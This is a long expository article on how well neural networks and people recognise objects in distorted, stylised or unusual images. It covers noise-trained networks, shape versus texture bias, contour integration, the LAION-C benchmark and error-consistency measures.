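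| Salt-and-pepper noise | not measured | 6.1% | 79.4% |

(Phase noise treats a picture as a sum of waves and shifts the waves at random. Uniform noise makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.)

The network trained on photographs beat people on photographs but lost to them on every distortion tested on both. Each specialist network beat people by 10 to 43 points on the distortion it was trained on.

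The specialists did much worse on one another's distortions. A simple fraction shows how much of the benefit carries over from training on distortion A to a test on distortion B:

transfer = (score after training on A − score after training on photographs) / (score after training on B − score after training on photographs)

All three scores come from the test on B. A transfer of 0 means that training on A was no help, and 1 means that it was as good as training on B. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise got 10.2% of the images with uniform noise right, so the transfer was (10.2 − 6.2) / (80.3 − 6.2) = 0.05. In the other direction the score was 6.2%, and the transfer was practically zero. To the human eye the two kinds of noise look much alike. (The researchers had only compared them informally, which is why the table has no human score for salt-and-pepper noise.)

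Training on a wider range of distortions barely helped networks handle new ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise, both for twice as long as the specialist networks. Each did well on the distortions it was trained on, but they scored only 11.0% and 13.6%, respectively, on the noise left out of their training.

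The network trained on blur was a partial exception. It scored 46.6% on phase noise and 39.8% on low contrast, which gives transfers of 0.40 and 0.35. But it scored only 7.3% on uniform noise, which is close to guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that people's scores prove that broad robustness is possible, since nobody has grown up with most of these exact distortions. They compare it to recognising things at a carnival through a first shower of confetti. People need less specific experience than ResNet-50, even though they have seen snowfall, grainy night photographs and perhaps television static. Nobody has studied hundreds of thousands of labelled noisy pictures, as the specialist networks did, and those networks still failed when the noise changed. The researchers left open whether the cause of this difference is the network's design, its other training images or the training procedure.

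### What a success after training can prove

ResNet-50 scored 6.2% on images with uniform noise after training on ordinary photographs, and 80.3% after training on images with that noise. As with VGG-16 on line drawings, the low score was due to the training images rather than a limit of the network's design. The human brain has a far more complicated structure, but a machine evidently doesn't need it to cope with this particular noise.

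The 80.3% doesn't show that the network would have coped without training on this noise. Someone had to know in advance which noise to train it on, and outside the laboratory nobody can list every distortion that a camera will meet. The training also makes the comparison now unfair to people, because the network has had far more practice with this noise than the participants, who had no similar training. Its 35-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which is better suited to seeing through noise.

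A high score also does not show that a machine uses the same parts of an image as people do. *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared the pixels that most affected each network's answer with the parts of the photograph that people thought were important for recognising the object, which they had highlighted in an online game called ClickMe. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell among the most accurate networks, which made more use of features such as background textures and even written labels in the picture. Of the hundreds of networks in a related analysis, 111 had reached human-level accuracy on ImageNet.

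When Linsley and colleagues rewarded networks for relying on the parts of images that people had highlighted, the networks' answers became more like people's, and their internal activity matched recordings from monkeys' brains more closely. This experiment changed the training objective, so it suggests that existing network designs can use human-like cues but don't learn them from labelled photographs alone.

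### Regularities that a program leaves behind

Researchers often make the extra training images with a program, because collecting a million real sketches or silhouettes is slow. But the program's rules may accidentally create patterns that predict the right answer. In Funke and colleagues' images of closed and open outlines, for example, loose line ends often revealed the answer.

Regularities in the training images can do harm even when they don't give the answer away. The program that added uniform noise first turned each photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30%. The network trained on its output, a ResNet-50, then recognised only 8.1% of ordinary colour photographs, barely more than by guessing, although people find these much easier than the noisy images. Someone who tested this network only on clean photographs might have wrongly concluded that ResNet-50 cannot recognise common objects.

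When a network trained on synthetic images fails on real or hand-made ones, the new images may be harder, or the network may depend on something found only in the synthetic images, such as lines of uniform thickness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on program-made sketches scores 90% on new sketches from the same program but 50% on hand-drawn ones. To find out why, an experimenter can train a copy of the network on the same number of hand-drawn sketches. If the copy scores 88% on new hand-drawn sketches, the mismatch between training and test images explains 38 of the 40 points. If it also scores about 50%, the mismatch is probably not the problem.

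It helps to vary everything that shouldn't matter, such as the objects' position, size and line thickness, and to write a second program to generate the test images. The same precautions apply to models fine-tuned on the artificial distortions of LAION-C, networks trained on abstract shapes and systems trained on synthetic grid puzzles.

Training on synthetic images can also work better than training on photographs, because a program can remove a cue that photographs always contain. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some networks on photographs of faces and others on textureless faces that differed only in geometry. The networks trained on photographs failed almost completely on textureless faces, while those trained on textureless faces did well on textured ones. A researcher who tested only the first group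 might have concluded that the networks couldn't perceive the geometry of a face. The researchers also got networks to learn geometry from coloured, textured faces by training them to identify the emotion as well as the person.

### Shape, texture and repainted photographs

The longest argument about training and design concerns shape, the overall form of an object, and texture, its surface pattern, such as fur or wrinkled skin. In a photograph of a cat, both indicate the same answer, so a high score on photographs doesn't show which one a network uses.

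Researchers from the same group as the distortion study separated shape from texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using "cue-conflict" images that had the shape of one thing and the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a cat with the skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape, while four networks trained on ImageNet more often named the texture.

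The usual measure is shape bias. If a system names the shape in *S* images and the texture in *T*, its shape bias is *S* / (*S* + *T*). ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%, compared with about 96% for people.

The researchers suspected that a network could solve most of ImageNet by recognising textures, because networks that could only use small patches of a photograph had done surprisingly well on it. They therefore made a new training set by style transfer, which keeps the layout of a photograph but repaints it with the colours and brushwork of another picture. They gave each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so a cat might have the surface of a seascape, and texture no longer predicted the label.

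After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. Only the training images had changed, so its preference for texture could not be a fixed property of its design.

It is less clear what the network learned. Style transfer also produced the cue-conflict test images, so the retrained network had trained on many similar images, while the original had trained on none. The result also shows only which of two cues the network prefers, and a network can stop using texture without becoming good at recognizing overall shape. It may instead rely on small pieces of outline, such as an ear or the curve of a tail.

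*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?* (2023) tested this with an odd-one-out task. People and networks had to tell an original image of an object from versions in which a program had distorted the overall shape but kept the texture and many of the smaller forms. People did far better than the networks. The network trained on repainted images did no better than one with standard training, and ViTs did no better than standard CNNs, although a ViT can relate distant parts of an image from the start. These results suggest that the earlier success came from ResNet-50 learning to ignore texture when trained on repainted images, with little sign that it also learned to perceive the whole shape.

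Shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, which is another weakness. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 images of 3D models with the wrong textures. When the outline was the only cue to shape, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35 / (35 + 27) = 56%, which suggests a mild preference for shape but doesn't show that they failed to recognise the shape in about two-thirds of the images. People recognised it in 87%.

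People were told to name the shape (or, in other trials, the texture), while the networks received no instruction. Cutler and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the gap between them, because even the networks' shape and texture answers added together fall well short of 87%. That argument is convincing about the instruction, but the images themselves could still explain the gap, because they were computer renderings with swapped surfaces and nobody had trained these networks on anything like them.

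The gap shrank when the renderings included shading and shadows. These cues helped people mainly at unusual viewing angles and helped networks most at ordinary ones. Cutler and colleagues think that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, while networks process it as another surface pattern. The experiment tested already trained networks without varying their training, so it doesn't show what they could learn.

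### The case for a limit of design

Baker and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that CNNs trained to recognise objects pick up short pieces of an outline and how neighbouring pieces relate, but don't seem to represent the shape as a whole. Kayyam (2026) goes further in *CNNs Don't See Shape* and argues that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs, and that more data or altered training images will not remove it.

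According to this argument, a CNN's first layers favour fine local patterns because they process small patches of the image. Later steps, called pooling, summarise neighbouring patches so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears, but this discards the exact positions of the parts, which define the overall shape.

Kayyam supports this with a deliberately simple experiment. The 5,000 training images measured 28 by 28 pixels, and each showed either a square with a striped texture or a circle with a dotted one. Size and position varied at random, so neither could give the answer away. Shape and texture always went together, and a network could solve the task with either. Kayyam trained four designs from scratch on these images, ten times each:

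- an ordinary CNN
- a ViT
- a multilayer perceptron, a plain network that has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels
- a "sparse" CNN, in which few units are active at once.

All four models solved new images of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the models' answers followed the texture. The models also found images with only texture easier than images with only shape. The sparse CNN used shape more than the others did, which is evidence that changing a model's design can make it rely more on shape. However, this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

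This experiment varied the network design and kept the training images the same. It can show which cue each design picks up when both cues are equally reliable. Because no network was trained on different images, the experiment can't rule out that they would change the result. The obvious control would be to give the squares and circles random textures, so that only shape predicted the answer.

If a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution, also relies on texture, then something other than convolution can produce the bias. For example, stripes and dots may be easier to tell apart than squares and circles in such tiny images.

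In response to the results with repainted photographs, Kayyam argues that such training changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the network relies on texture again when the images change. The odd-one-out results fit this argument quite well, but they come from one kind of altered training set, and a better one might still work.

*Teaching deep networks to see shape* (2024) also used artificial images, but varied which cues were present in training. Some network designs failed to learn shape even when it was the only cue that predicted the answer. Others learned it in that case but neglected it when colour or texture was also available. The first result points to a limit of the design, at least under the training procedure used. The second is a preference, which the paper attributes to how the learning procedure updates the network. Kayyam's experiment can't distinguish such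 a limit from a preference.

In another large comparison, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some versions were black silhouettes, some showed a texture such as fur without any outline, and some filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. Every network did worse than people when only the overall shape was left, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions that the systems sometimes mistook an altered picture for a crossword puzzle, which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

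Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the researchers see the gap as structural and "not a data problem or a scale problem", but later says their leading hypothesis for the cause is standard training on large collections of images, in which texture and label nearly always go together. The two statements are compatible only if the first means that more of the same data wouldn't help. Different data might still help, and Voss lists synthetic images and 3D models among the possible remedies.

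The study supports the conclusion that current networks recognise silhouettes worse than people, but it can't determine whether the cause is their design or their training. The networks differed widely in both, so the weakness is unlikely to belong to one family of models. They could still have a design feature or a gap in training in common. If nearly all of them learned mainly from photographs, they had little experience of silhouettes, which people know from shadows, road signs and icons. To support a conclusion about design, someone would have to train several of these networks on silhouettes of other objects and find that they still performed worse than people.

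Work on 3D shapes provides better evidence that design matters. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way* (2026) describes how Shuhao Fu and colleagues tested people and two kinds of network on objects that consisted only of scattered points. They thinned out the points, distorted local details and scrambled the parts. By removing components from the networks, they found that hierarchical abstraction, which summarises small groups of points into larger ones step by step, was critical for human-like results. This tests design directly, so the conclusion is stronger than one from a survey of finished models. However, the study used only point clouds, and a component that helps under one kind of training may be less important under another.

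### The case for training

In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) kept the network designs the same and varied the training. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on 16 ImageNet categories with standard images, blur, two kinds of noise, or snow, fog and rain. Twenty people per condition watched an extremely blurred or noisy picture gradually become clearer until they recognised the object. The researchers recorded how much distortion remained at that point and found the corresponding threshold for each network.

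Blur training helped with both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and a little with blur, and training on bad weather helped least. The strength of the distortion seemed to matter most, because networks trained on mild noise did about as badly as those trained on weather. Every network trained on degraded images also matched human thresholds more closely than the standard networks did, and those trained on noise came closest.

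These results are more encouraging than those of 2018, when training on blur barely improved performance on uniform noise. However, Parde and colleagues looked for the strongest distortion a network could tolerate, while Geirhos and colleagues tested performance at a fixed strength. A network could improve on mild noise and still be close to guessing at the strength used in 2018. The designs and training details also differed. Only the training images varied within the 2026 experiment, which supports the conclusion that experience causes part of the difference in robustness between standard CNNs and people. The experiment provides no direct evidence about overall shape.

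Babies' vision is blurry, with weak contrast and colour, and sharpens over the years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on images that improved in a similar way. It used two training sets, of 0.28 million and 1.5 million images, both tiny compared with those used for web-trained models. On cue-conflict images in 16 categories, the networks reached a shape bias close to the human range. The study set the lower end of that range at 88%, the average for children aged four to six.

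The training used no style-transferred pictures, so practice with them can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that the order and quality of the training images can produce a preference for shape without a new network design. But the test measures only which cue a network prefers, and the odd-one-out results suggest that a network can prefer shape without having a sense of the whole shape. A network trained this way would need to pass a test like the odd-one-out test, or the one with silhouettes from New York, before anyone could say the gap between people and machines had closed.

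Seeing a whole shape depends partly on contour integration, the ability to join separate pieces of an outline into one line. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) at EPFL in Lausanne tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. Each had to choose which of 12 everyday objects, such as a banana or a shovel, a broken-up outline showed. The outline consisted of either dots or short line segments, which also indicate a direction. Guessing would be correct about 8% of the time.

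People and networks were perfect on the original colour photographs. On the fragments, people scored from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the outline was left, while most networks stayed only slightly above chance. Some networks had trouble even with complete outlines, so their difficulties began before they had to join any fragments. People and some networks did better with line segments than with dots, so those networks were making some use of the segments' direction.

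The networks had already been trained on very different collections of images. The group's earlier paper on the experiment, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), used those differences to look for a cause. The networks that came closest to people had learned from billions of images, and those with better contour integration were better at recognising objects and coping with distortions. The paper suggests that a network can learn contour integration from enough data. Herzog and colleagues are more cautious in 2026. They report that all the networks did far worse than people on the fragments, and that contour integration seemed unrelated to how well a network recognised objects in general.

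Kayyam lists contour integration, the joining of line fragments into a contour, among the mechanisms that today's networks lack, and proposes adding it through feedback connections, which send signals from later layers back to earlier ones. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes an experiment that counts against the need for feedback. Fenil Doshi and colleagues expected AlexNet to fail at joining line fragments, because its signals travel only from the first layer to the last, but it did much better than they expected. Doshi doesn't take this to mean that feedback is unimportant, and joining lines is much less than recognising a banana in them. Still, the result shows that a network without feedback can do this step.

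The link between contour integration and training set size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EPFL researchers didn't assign the training sets. Networks trained on billions of images also tend to be larger and newer, with different designs and training methods. Collections of that size also contain many more line drawings, logos and diagrams than ImageNet does, so the benefit might come from a few million relevant pictures rather than the total number. The LAION experiments showed how much such pictures can matter even when the training set stays the same size. Researchers could run a similar experiment with broken outlines by training one network design on equally large collections with different numbers of line drawings.

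## Making test images that are new to both people and machines

Researchers can search or change a machine's training images, but they can't do the same with the images a person has seen, because nobody has a record of them. Instead, they have estimated how much people see, measured how hard people find each kind of image, and made images so odd that neither people nor machines are likely to have seen anything like them.

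### How much people have seen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, based their estimate on fixations, the brief rests the eyes make on one spot after another, about three times a second. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has made about 254 million fixations. Many of these bring in nothing new, since a child may spend an hour looking around the same room. Huber and colleagues therefore counted one new image about every eight seconds for a low estimate and about one a second for a high one. The table compares the results with the training of four CNNs.

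| Learner | Images seen, counting repeats | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 11 to 85 million | unknown |
| Child of 14 | 32 to 259 million | unknown |
| Adult of 28 | 84 to 675 million | unknown |
| VGG-19 | 95 million | 1.28 million |
| ResNeXt | 115 million | 1.28 million |
| BiT-M | 420 million | 14 million |
| SWAG | 7.2 billion | 3.6 billion |

The same study tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. In two of its three experiments, participants saw a distorted photograph for 0.3 seconds and then pointed to one of 16 categories on a sheet. The experimenters told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures, or had left them out in the rain.

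Children aged four to six recognised fewer objects than adults even without distortion, largely because they did badly in some categories. For example, they got 36% of the undistorted clocks right, compared with 97% for adults. But distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults'. On the harder images they beat VGG-19 and ResNeXt by 15 to 30 points, although both networks had processed more images than a five-year-old has seen, even by the high estimate. SWAG roughly equalled children aged 13 to 15, at about 65%, but only after processing 7.2 billion images, nine times the number of fixations a 14-year-old has made.

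This suggests that people's robustness doesn't come from the number of images they have seen, but the comparison depends on how one counts. If we count only distinct images, BiT-M learned from 14 million, which is close to the low estimate for a child of six or seven, and it did about as well as children of that age. A fixation also differs from a training image because a child sees objects move, picks them up and hears them. Huber and colleagues suggest that this richer experience may be one reason children need fewer images.

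The choice of photographs also favoured people. To avoid discouraging the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This removed some photographs that people find hard, but none of those that only networks find hard.

Totals like these don't show which kinds of image a person has seen. A five-year-old may have seen 50 million images, none of them covered in black and white dots.

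### Difficulty as a measure of unfamiliarity

The difficulty score of Xu and colleagues, which treats images as more OOD for people the further they lower people's accuracy, uses the logit of an accuracy *a*:

logit(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%. The score itself is a standard statistical measure called Glass's delta:

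Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on clean images) / standard deviation of the logits on clean images

Suppose, in a made-up example, that people get 95% of clean images and 75% of distorted ones right, and that the standard deviation is 0.4. The logits are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so the score is (1.10 − 2.94) / 0.4, or about −4.6. A more negative score means the distorted images are harder compared with the clean ones.

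The score depends heavily on the standard deviation, which describes how much clean accuracy varies between people and experiments. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the same accuracies would give a score of about −9.2. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, even if the images are identical.

Xu and colleagues applied the score to human answers collected for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The data covered 65 conditions, most of them a single distortion at a single strength. A clustering method sorted the scores into four groups. The reference group was about as easy as clean photographs, near-OOD images lowered accuracy moderately, and far-OOD images lowered it a lot. In the extreme-OOD group, people did no better than guessing.

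The extreme group contained 11 of the 65 conditions, including the strongest blur and photographs with only 1% of their contrast left. Xu and colleagues advise against using such images to compare people with machines. If people can't see anything in a picture, their answers don't show how they see. Averages that include these conditions could be misleading, although the 2021 study's summary scores already excluded any condition in which people averaged less than 20%.

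The boundary between near and far is less natural than the boundary at chance. The far group was loosely spread, perhaps because the data contained few conditions of that difficulty. Still, sorting images by difficulty seems to capture a real pattern in people's errors, because conditions of similar difficulty led people to confuse categories in similar ways. This effect was much stronger than the effect of sharing a type of distortion (0.60 standard deviations compared with 0.16). Some of the difficulty effect may be due to chance, because people make few errors on the easier images.

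The main objection to this score is that difficulty is not the same as novelty, as the example of driving in fog showed. A strong blur erases information that practice cannot bring back. By contrast, people must see far fewer sideways photographs than upright ones, but their accuracy on sideways photographs was not significantly lower than on clean ones. With only four people per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference. By this score, sideways photographs would count as more familiar than foggy ones.

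To separate lack of experience from lost information, researchers could let people practise on a distortion, with feedback, and then test them on new photographs with the same distortion. If people improved quickly, lack of experience must have been part of the difficulty, whereas no improvement would mean the images had probably lost too much information. Without such an experiment, the score can help researchers choose equally hard images of different kinds, but it can't show that any of them are new to people.

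### Six distortions made for a benchmark

*LAION-C* is an attempt to make images that nobody has had practice with. Its starting point was a problem with an older benchmark, ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage to photographs. These distortions were new to networks trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurry and badly compressed photographs, so web-trained models have seen plenty of them. The researchers therefore wrote programs for six stranger distortions:

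- Mosaic replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts pieces of the photograph sideways and misaligns its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter or darker.

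Each distortion has five strengths, which the researchers set so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance, either for people or for a standard ViT. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest. The original photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, with 273 in each of 16 categories such as dog, boat and chair. The researchers manually removed photographs that showed objects from two categories or required knowledge of a particular culture. They ended up with about 131,000 distorted images.

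Nineteen students took part in the laboratory experiment. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. Each person judged 600 images, which gave 11,400 answers in total. Nobody saw more than two of the distortions, and the warm-up used different ones, so that people couldn't get used to the test distortions beforehand. The researchers also tested 58 vision models and two commercial VLMs from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

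### Are the images really new?

The researchers checked in three ways whether their images were more novel than ImageNet-C's. First, they searched the LAION web collection for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related ideas, and easily found similar images. This is good evidence that the older distortions are familiar to web-trained models, but we can learn little from it about the new ones.

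Second, they compared the models' accuracy on versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 categories. The models did well on ImageNet-C but much worse on LAION-C, where accuracy also differed more from model to model.

Third, they measured each benchmark's distance from the LAION collection using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Like nearest-neighbour similarity, FID relies on a network that turns each image into a vector, but it compares the average and spread of one whole collection's vectors with those of the other. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

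FID has the opposite weakness to nearest-neighbour similarity. It can miss a few thousand close matches in a collection of hundreds of millions, because they would hardly change the collection's average. Such matches may well exist, because photo mosaics and glitch art are popular on the web and the program for the Glitched images was based on a public tool for making such effects. A nearest-neighbour search would have been a useful fourth check.

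The second check is partly circular. The researchers reason that if models solve one test almost perfectly and do much worse on another, the harder test is probably less familiar to them. But familiar images can also be hard. The benchmark is also meant to measure how well models handle new images, and by this reasoning, if a model handled them very well, the images would seem familiar. The researchers had also selected distortions that models did poorly on in early trials, so the low scores were partly a result of that selection.

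Nobody checked whether the images were new to people. Most people have looked at things through railings or leaves, which is a little like seeing them behind vertical lines or stickers. Still, it is reasonable to assume that few of the students had ever practised on images this extreme.

LAION-C's distortions may be OOD for both people and machines, but the subjects and composition of the underlying photographs are familiar to many of the machines. The photographs come from ImageNet, and many of the tested models had trained on other ImageNet photographs. Those models had learned how ImageNet photographs typically look, including which backgrounds go with which objects, while the students presumably hadn't.

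### Can anyone solve them?

Low scores could also mean that a distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a large ViT model on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. If the model then did well on the test images, enough information must have remained.

The table gives average accuracy over all five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%. The "best model" column covers models without this fine-tuning.

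| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Large ViT before fine-tuning | Large ViT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
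| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the ViT's accuracy on every distortion. On mosaics, for example, it rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. On the strongest vertical lines it rose from 19% to 90%, so even those images contained enough information for a trained observer. On the strongest mosaics it rose only from 15% to 48%. The researchers think these mosaics and the strongest stickers might have been too difficult, though they say more careful fine-tuning might raise accuracy further.

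The fine-tuning results also suggest that the images were new to the ViT, without relying on the circular argument. If its earlier training data had included many mosaics, fine-tuning on more of them should have helped less. The 35-point gain suggests that the data included few, or at least few with useful labels. The evidence is weaker for the luminance checkerboard, where the ViT started at 88.2% and had little room to improve.

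The fine-tuned ViT also beat the best person on all six distortions, so the images contained information that people missed. But this doesn't show that people can't use that information, because the ViT, like the networks trained on a single distortion, had far more training than the people did.

Even without fine-tuning, the best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions. They were ahead by 18 points on stickers, 35 on the luminance checkerboard and 41 on geometric shapes. The two were practically equal on glitched images. People led by about 4 points on mosaics, and the best person beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

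The smaller differences mean little, because each distortion had only about six human participants. Comparing the best of dozens of models with the best of six people also favors the models. But neither problem could explain a lead of 35 or 41 points. The best overall model, a large ViT called EVA, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, so a similar study using only older networks would have found that people did much better.

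This undermines the general claim that machines fail when images become strange enough, though how the successful models did it is less clear. Some models still choose the right category when stickers hide nearly all of an object, and the researchers suspect that they use scraps of the background. A bit of open water, for instance, makes a boat more likely than a chair, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the mostly hidden boat. Placing the objects on unrelated backgrounds before adding the distortions would show how much of the models' lead depends on the background.

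### Failing on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. It measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images more often than chance would produce given their accuracies.

If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their successes are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

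expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that actually occurred:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means that the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance.

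Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a machine gets 90 right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they are both right on 75 images and both wrong on 5, observed agreement is 0.80, and κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. We would expect only 2 shared failures by chance, so the two share some difficulties, but there are also 15 images that only the machine gets right and 5 that only the person does.

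Now suppose both get 80 images right. If they fail on the same 20 images, κ is 1. If they share 4 failures, as expected by chance, κ is 0. If they share none, κ is −0.25. Both observers have 80% accuracy in all three cases, so they would get the same score on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would need to copy from the other, while deciding the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. For example, a κ of 0.33 means they agree as often as they would if one copied a third of the other's answers.

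Two observers who used exactly the same method should mostly fail on the same images, so a low κ suggests that their methods differ. A high κ is weaker evidence that they share a method, because different methods can lead to the same failures. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with two computer programs that sort a list in different ways and always produce the same result.

Their 2020 study found large differences between people and CNNs on cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. It was just as low between people and CORnet-S, a network whose designers modelled it on the brain by passing signals through the same layers repeatedly. But κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks failed on largely the same images despite their different designs.

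### The 2021 comparison

The next year, Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of unusual images, and collected 85,120 human answers. Five sets changed the style of the pictures, for example to sketches or silhouettes, and twelve added distortions such as blur, noise or rotation. Several people saw each image, so the researchers could compare people with one another. They couldn't do this in their 2018 study because it had shown people different images.

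The best models already matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets, but more accurate models were not always more human-like in their mistakes. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, had the highest average accuracy, 83%, and an average κ with people of 0.17. ResNet-50 had a higher κ, 0.21, although its accuracy averaged just 56%. CLIP had the highest κ, 0.28, with an accuracy of 71%.

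These results are now mainly of historical interest as a test of generalisation, since web-trained models have seen many sketches, silhouettes and low-quality photographs. The κ values also need to be interpreted with caution, because the highest possible κ depends on how similar the two accuracies are. If a person gets 70% of images right and a machine gets 95%, κ can't exceed about 0.22, even if the person also fails on every image the machine gets wrong. Part of Noisy Student's low κ could be due to its high accuracy.

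The same arithmetic could help to explain why more accurate models made more human-like errors on only some of the sets. They did so on five, including sketches and silhouettes, where people were still more accurate than the models, but not on the other twelve, where many models had overtaken people. When a model is less accurate than people, improving it brings it closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest possible κ. Once it has overtaken them, further improvement widens the gap and lowers that maximum.

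Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and confirmed the main finding that people's errors resemble one another more than they resemble any model's, but many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable. With 400 images, the 95% range for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. In the earlier example with 100 images, the margin of error on the κ of 0.23 would be about 0.23 either way, so the true value could be zero. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy near 75%.

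The caution about accuracy also applies to the study by Xu and colleagues, which used error consistency and a related measure to compare 31 models with people. Its abstract and introduction contradict each other about which design makes more human-like errors, but the detailed results support the abstract. CNNs matched people's errors better than ViTs on near-OOD images but worse on far-OOD images. CLIP and similar models, which learn from captions, did well on both.

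Differences in accuracy may explain some of this. A CNN that is close to guessing on heavily distorted images can't have a high κ with people who still recognise half of them. One of the nine "ViTs", EfficientNet, is actually a CNN. The CLIP models had trained on far more images than most of the others, so their advantage may come from the extra data and not from learning with captions.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different failures

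On LAION-C, models are highly accurate but agree with people only to a limited extent. The text gives κ between people and models as 0 to 0.4, while the chart's caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. In the 2021 study, the models' averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. The researchers conclude that models have become much more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two ranges are hard to compare. The 2021 study calculated κ separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaged the results, whereas LAION-C compared each model with a single list of human answers. If such a list mixes easy and hard images, κ can rise simply because people and machines both do worse on the hard ones. In an extreme case, a person and a machine might both recognise every weakly distorted image and no strongly distorted one, which would give a κ of 1.

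LAION-C also has only one human answer for each image, so researchers can't use it to measure how well people agree with one another. They need that baseline to judge a model, because κ between two people is usually far below 1. A κ of 0.4 between a person and a model would be a large shortfall if people reached 0.8 with each other, but not if they also reached 0.4.

A person and a model can reach the same accuracy over thousands of images while failing on different ones, because they use different clues. A person who relies on an object's outline may fail when vertical lines break up the outline, while a model that relies on colour and background may still succeed. The model may fail on a boat photographed in a garage, which the person recognises easily.

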